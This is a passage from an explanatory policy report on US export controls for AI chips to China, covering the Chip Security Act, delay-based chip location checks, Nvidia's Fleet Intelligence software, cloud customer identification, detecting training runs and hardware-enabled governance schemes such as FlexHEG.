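A developer with a fifth of the computation would be about 19 months behind, and one with a tenth about 27 months. But AISI found that the best open models, both of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking. Chinese laboratories use mixture of experts to get more from each operation, and they train on answers from American models, which probably makes up some of the difference. They may also have more computing capacity than outsiders can see, some of it smuggled and some of it rented.

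Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If the reports are right, some of China's success came under a sales ban that was easy to avoid, so it can't show how Chinese developers would do under a stricter one. The reports also don't show that a stricter ban would stop these developers, who could put more of their remaining chips into their best models and offer less to customers. The first effects might therefore be slower services, higher prices and fewer experiments, which benchmark scores don't measure.

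China's own chips are the main long-term alternative. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips might break American rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them in violation of US export controls. The warning may deter a bank in Singapore, but Chinese developers have little to lose by using the chips. Nvidia lobbied against the new rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the US. Nvidia had sales to protect, but its argument is plausible, since customers who can't rent its chips might turn to Huawei. However, China was already building up its chip industry, and Huawei can benefit from the limits only if it can make enough good chips.

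American policy on H200s is also inconsistent. The government allows limited sales to China under licence, while the new rule restricts a Chinese company's use of the same chip in Malaysia. There is some logic in this, because officials can count the chips they license, but a developer that gets enough licensed H200s has less need to rent any. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that when BIS announced the rule, President Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing".

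The rental contracts that Chinese companies sought in early November may not help them for long, because existing centres also need a licence by February. A larger test is a Malaysian data centre called A201, which the New York Times identified in reporting relayed by Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. The centre, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, is due to open in 2027 and is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. It would almost certainly exceed the threshold. If BIS routinely grants licences to centres like this one, Chinese developers will lose little besides time and privacy.

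## Proposals to verify the location and use of AI chips

When BIS licenses an export of AI chips, it has to either trust the buyer to keep the chips at the licensed location or send an inspector to check. Engineers and legislators have proposed ways to check remotely where a chip is, who is renting it and whether it is training a large model. Some of these methods already work in a basic form, while others would need new chips.

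### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against chip smuggling, introduced in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can find out whether anyone has diverted them to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

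Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. But Eastland relies on unnamed sources, and as of 4 December Congress had not published the final text or voted on it.

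The act may involve less tracking than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose from about four mechanisms, one of which is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives also lists periodic certification by an American company and location checks over the internet. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. This seems right, since an audit announced weeks ahead would catch only careless smugglers.

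The department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, and could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a "kill switch" for disabling chips.

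### How a delay limits the distance

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity, a process called attestation. To check a chip's location, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

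If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the distance d to the chip is limited by

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Signals can travel about 50% faster over radio and laser links, so a cautious official would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

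Suppose a buyer claims to have a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and there is a landmark in neighbouring Singapore. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can't get round this by leaving a relay in Johor, because the relay would have to pass the number on to Shenzhen and wait for the chip's signature.

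Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions indirect routes and network congestion as causes, and the chip also needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the upper limit on the chip's distance. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only a reason for officials to investigate further.

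The method also works badly near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

The check fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because an ordinary computer in Johor could then respond in the chip's place. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. The paper also describes a more private version, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmarks and reveals only that it is in a permitted area.

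*The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but a large smuggling operation would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Smugglers would probably find it easier to leave the chips switched off during an audit and blame a power failure, so officials would need to treat long periods without a response as suspicious.

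### What trials have shown

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the delay check for Nvidia's H100 chips, which shows that the method can run on chips already in use. Google reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* attributes to two unnamed sources. However, Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its own chips are.

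*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial that measured the delay between a cloud machine and 30 landmarks around the world. The tightest single limit put the machine within 3,168 kilometres of one landmark. A test using all the measurements rejected nine of 11 false locations and accepted the true one.

A limit of 3,168 kilometres is too loose for this purpose, since a circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The false locations in the trial were also scattered across the globe, which made them easier to reject than one just over a border would be. But the researchers used whatever landmarks were available. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes placing trusted servers in or near the main data centre hubs, where the delays would be much shorter. One of the 169 landmarks that responded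 in the trial was registered in the wrong place, which is another reason for a government to run its own landmarks.

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimates that a landmark network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or about as much as 25 AI chips with their share of a server. Other methods need more staff or are easier to cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends saving inspections for high-risk exports because they take so much work, and warns that an operator could stage a video inspection or fake it with AI. Inspectors could use delay checks to decide which sites to visit first.

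### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

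Nvidia's actions have since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that data centre operators install to monitor their chips. The software estimates the chips' locations partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity) outside the US to use the software. The software could then show the identity and location of their customers' chips in a BIS audit.

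The requirement has large gaps. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement, fewer than CNAS's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia gave no timetable and did not say how the location audits would work. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on the H100's generation of chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for the two later generations. For older chips, an auditor would have to rely more on data from the operator's own machines. The requirement also wouldn't cover smugglers who buy through a university or a shell company, because it applies only to neoclouds.

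Nvidia has also objected that Congress should not put backdoors, kill switches or spyware into its chips. The bill's text answers the objection to kill switches, but security is a fair concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme to build telephones with a way around their encryption. The comparison is poor for a simple delay check, in which a chip signs a number without unlocking anyone's data. It fits better if the tracking software can read other things on the machine or accept outside commands.

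In any case, a location check says nothing about who is renting the chip.

### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned any company that opened an account, and make their foreign resellers run similar checks.

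The second part of the proposal, on AI, would have required cloud companies to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Officials would have learned about the training run, but the requirement would not have stopped it.

The plan for identity checks came from an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and the plan for reports on training came from one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports but not for the identity checks.

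The November 2026 rule on remote computing requires narrower checks than the 2024 proposal, covering only whether a large customer has Chinese or certain other owners. But it reaches foreign data centres unconnected to an American cloud company, which the proposal would have missed. A developer in Beijing could have avoided the proposal's checks by renting from a Malaysian operator.

Neither approach reliably exposes a front company with genuine documents and a local director. To catch one, a cloud company would have to notice, for example, that a two-year-old trading firm had suddenly rented 5,000 chips, and ask why. Criminals who need only a few chips can rent them under a stolen identity.

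### Recognising a training run from outside

A cloud company's invoices show how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so the company can already calculate the largest training run the customer could do on them. At their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold for the most capable models.

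The company could look at how the chips behave to tell whether the customer is training a model or only running one. In a large training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data and then exchange results before starting the next. Their power use rises and falls together, traffic between them is heavy and regular, and the work continues day and night for weeks. The run also periodically pauses or writes a large file to save a checkpoint. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load tends to follow its customers' waking hours, more data goes in and out of the building, and small groups of chips work independently.

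None of this requires reading the customer's data. Nvidia (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence already collects power use, chip utilisation, memory traffic and the condition of the links between chips. But the company offers these readings as a way to find faults and idle equipment, and makes no claim about how accurately they could identify training runs.

The main uncertainty is accuracy, because some other work looks similar to training. Scientific simulations also keep many chips synchronised. Reinforcement learning mixes training with long periods in which the model generates answers, so it may look like ordinary use. A customer who wants to hide a training run can fill the pauses with useless calculations or divide the job among several accounts. A convincing test would have to include customers who try to deceive the provider.

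The method could still be useful with a fairly high error rate, because few customers rent thousands of chips. If a provider has 200 such customers and the test wrongly flags 5% of those who are not training anything, the provider makes at most ten unnecessary phone calls. At the same error rate, an API provider that screens 100 million conversations a day would wrongly flag up to five million of them.

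### Signed reports and FlexHEG

A data centre's operator could falsify the readings it collects, so several proposals would have each chip count the operations it performs and sign the total with its key. A government or a treaty body could add up the signed totals and check a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train" without seeing the model or its data.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the rules could change over time, and that either the chip's owner or a group of states, by agreement, could set them. Two rival countries could use such chips to prove to each other that neither was secretly training a model above an agreed size.

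Much of this has only been proposed. The full version would need new chips, and Gomes notes that early versions might have to either be less secure or use simpler rules. Confidential computing already exists, but mostly in ordinary processors. Gomes cites a test in which a small DeepSeek model produced about 26 tokens a second this way. Graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors, so this method is too slow for a leading model.

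| Method | What works in some form | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | An H100 prototype; Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | A government network of landmarks near data centres |
| Recognising training | Readings of power, traffic and chip use | A test that holds up against customers who hide their work |
| Signed workload reports | Chips that can sign their identity | Chips that count and sign the operations in a training run |
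| Operating licences | Designs for licences checked in a chip's firmware | Chips that slow down or stop when a licence expires |
| FlexHEG | Some of the components | The complete enclosure and processor |

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before connecting. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a complete shutdown too drastic for most threats because it would also stop other work on the same system, and prefers hardware that can slow a chip down gradually. Either method would give whoever issues the licences much more power than a location check would.

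### Could hardware controls replace restrictions on weights?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should control chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies, instead of closing access to open weights. Anyone can copy weights, so he compares them to encryption software, which the US failed to contain in the 1990s. Most countries also can't train a leading model and depend on open weights to build their own services. If a government cuts off that access, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools and foreign providers, where nobody can supervise their use.

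He proposes starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Chips would also have to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their functions.

The comparison between weights and chips is sound, but Gomes's evidence that restrictions drive people elsewhere is weaker. He cites chip smuggling, but that is a response to hardware controls, so it counts against his own remedy at least as much as against controls on weights. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Employees ignoring their employers' rules is little evidence of what a developer in Brasília would do if a new model were not published.

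His second rule also conflicts with his aim of keeping models open. If anyone can download the weights, they can run them on hardware outside the scheme. The rule would work only if developers locked the weights to approved chips, and weights locked this way would not be open in the usual sense. For the most capable models, Gomes is in effect proposing a hardware-enforced restriction on weights.

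Small models are the hardest case for hardware controls. Gomes criticises the EU's compute threshold because removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation. He cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safeguards of one of OpenAI's models. But his first rule also has a threshold that would miss the same training. People can also run compressed versions of many open models on home computers, and no rule on data centre chips would cover those machines.

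Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme for years. Gomes replies that governments also phased out leaded petrol gradually, and that covering new chips is enough to start with. His argument is reasonable for large training runs, because if the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the share of capacity without it would fall to an eighth in three years. But the old chips would still work, and someone who steals a model with a trillion parameters needs only about 16 of them to run it.

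A dishonest developer could also split a training run across many sites. If the threshold for a signed record were 10^25 operations, a run of 10^26 divided equally among 20 sites would appear as 20 runs of 5 × 10^24, each too small to report. Officials could add up the totals if every chip reported its work regardless of size. They would still have to show that the 20 sites were training the same model, which heavy data traffic between the sites would suggest.

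Tampering matters more with FlexHEG than with location checks. The owner has the chip for years and can open it in a laboratory, and a state would gain a great deal by defeating the mechanism once and repeating the method on thousands of chips. FlexHEG is intended to withstand even states, but nobody can test that until it is built. A state could also avoid FlexHEG by using domestic chips, as China could with Huawei's.

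Gomes cites warnings that governments could use the same controls to watch legitimate research, favour certain companies or shut down computing they find inconvenient. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, keeping public records that nobody can secretly alter, letting civil society groups inspect those records, and making the rules expire unless governments renew them. These conditions are sensible, but they depend on governments accepting limits on a power they would already have built into every chip.

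The scheme could also deepen the dependence that Gomes wants to reduce. According to figures he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15%. He suggests that regional authorities, for example under the African Union or Mercosur, check compliance locally, and that the process use open standards so that no single company controls it. Without these measures, a Brazilian hospital that needs no permission today to run an open model on its own machines would need a licence that a foreign government could refuse to renew.
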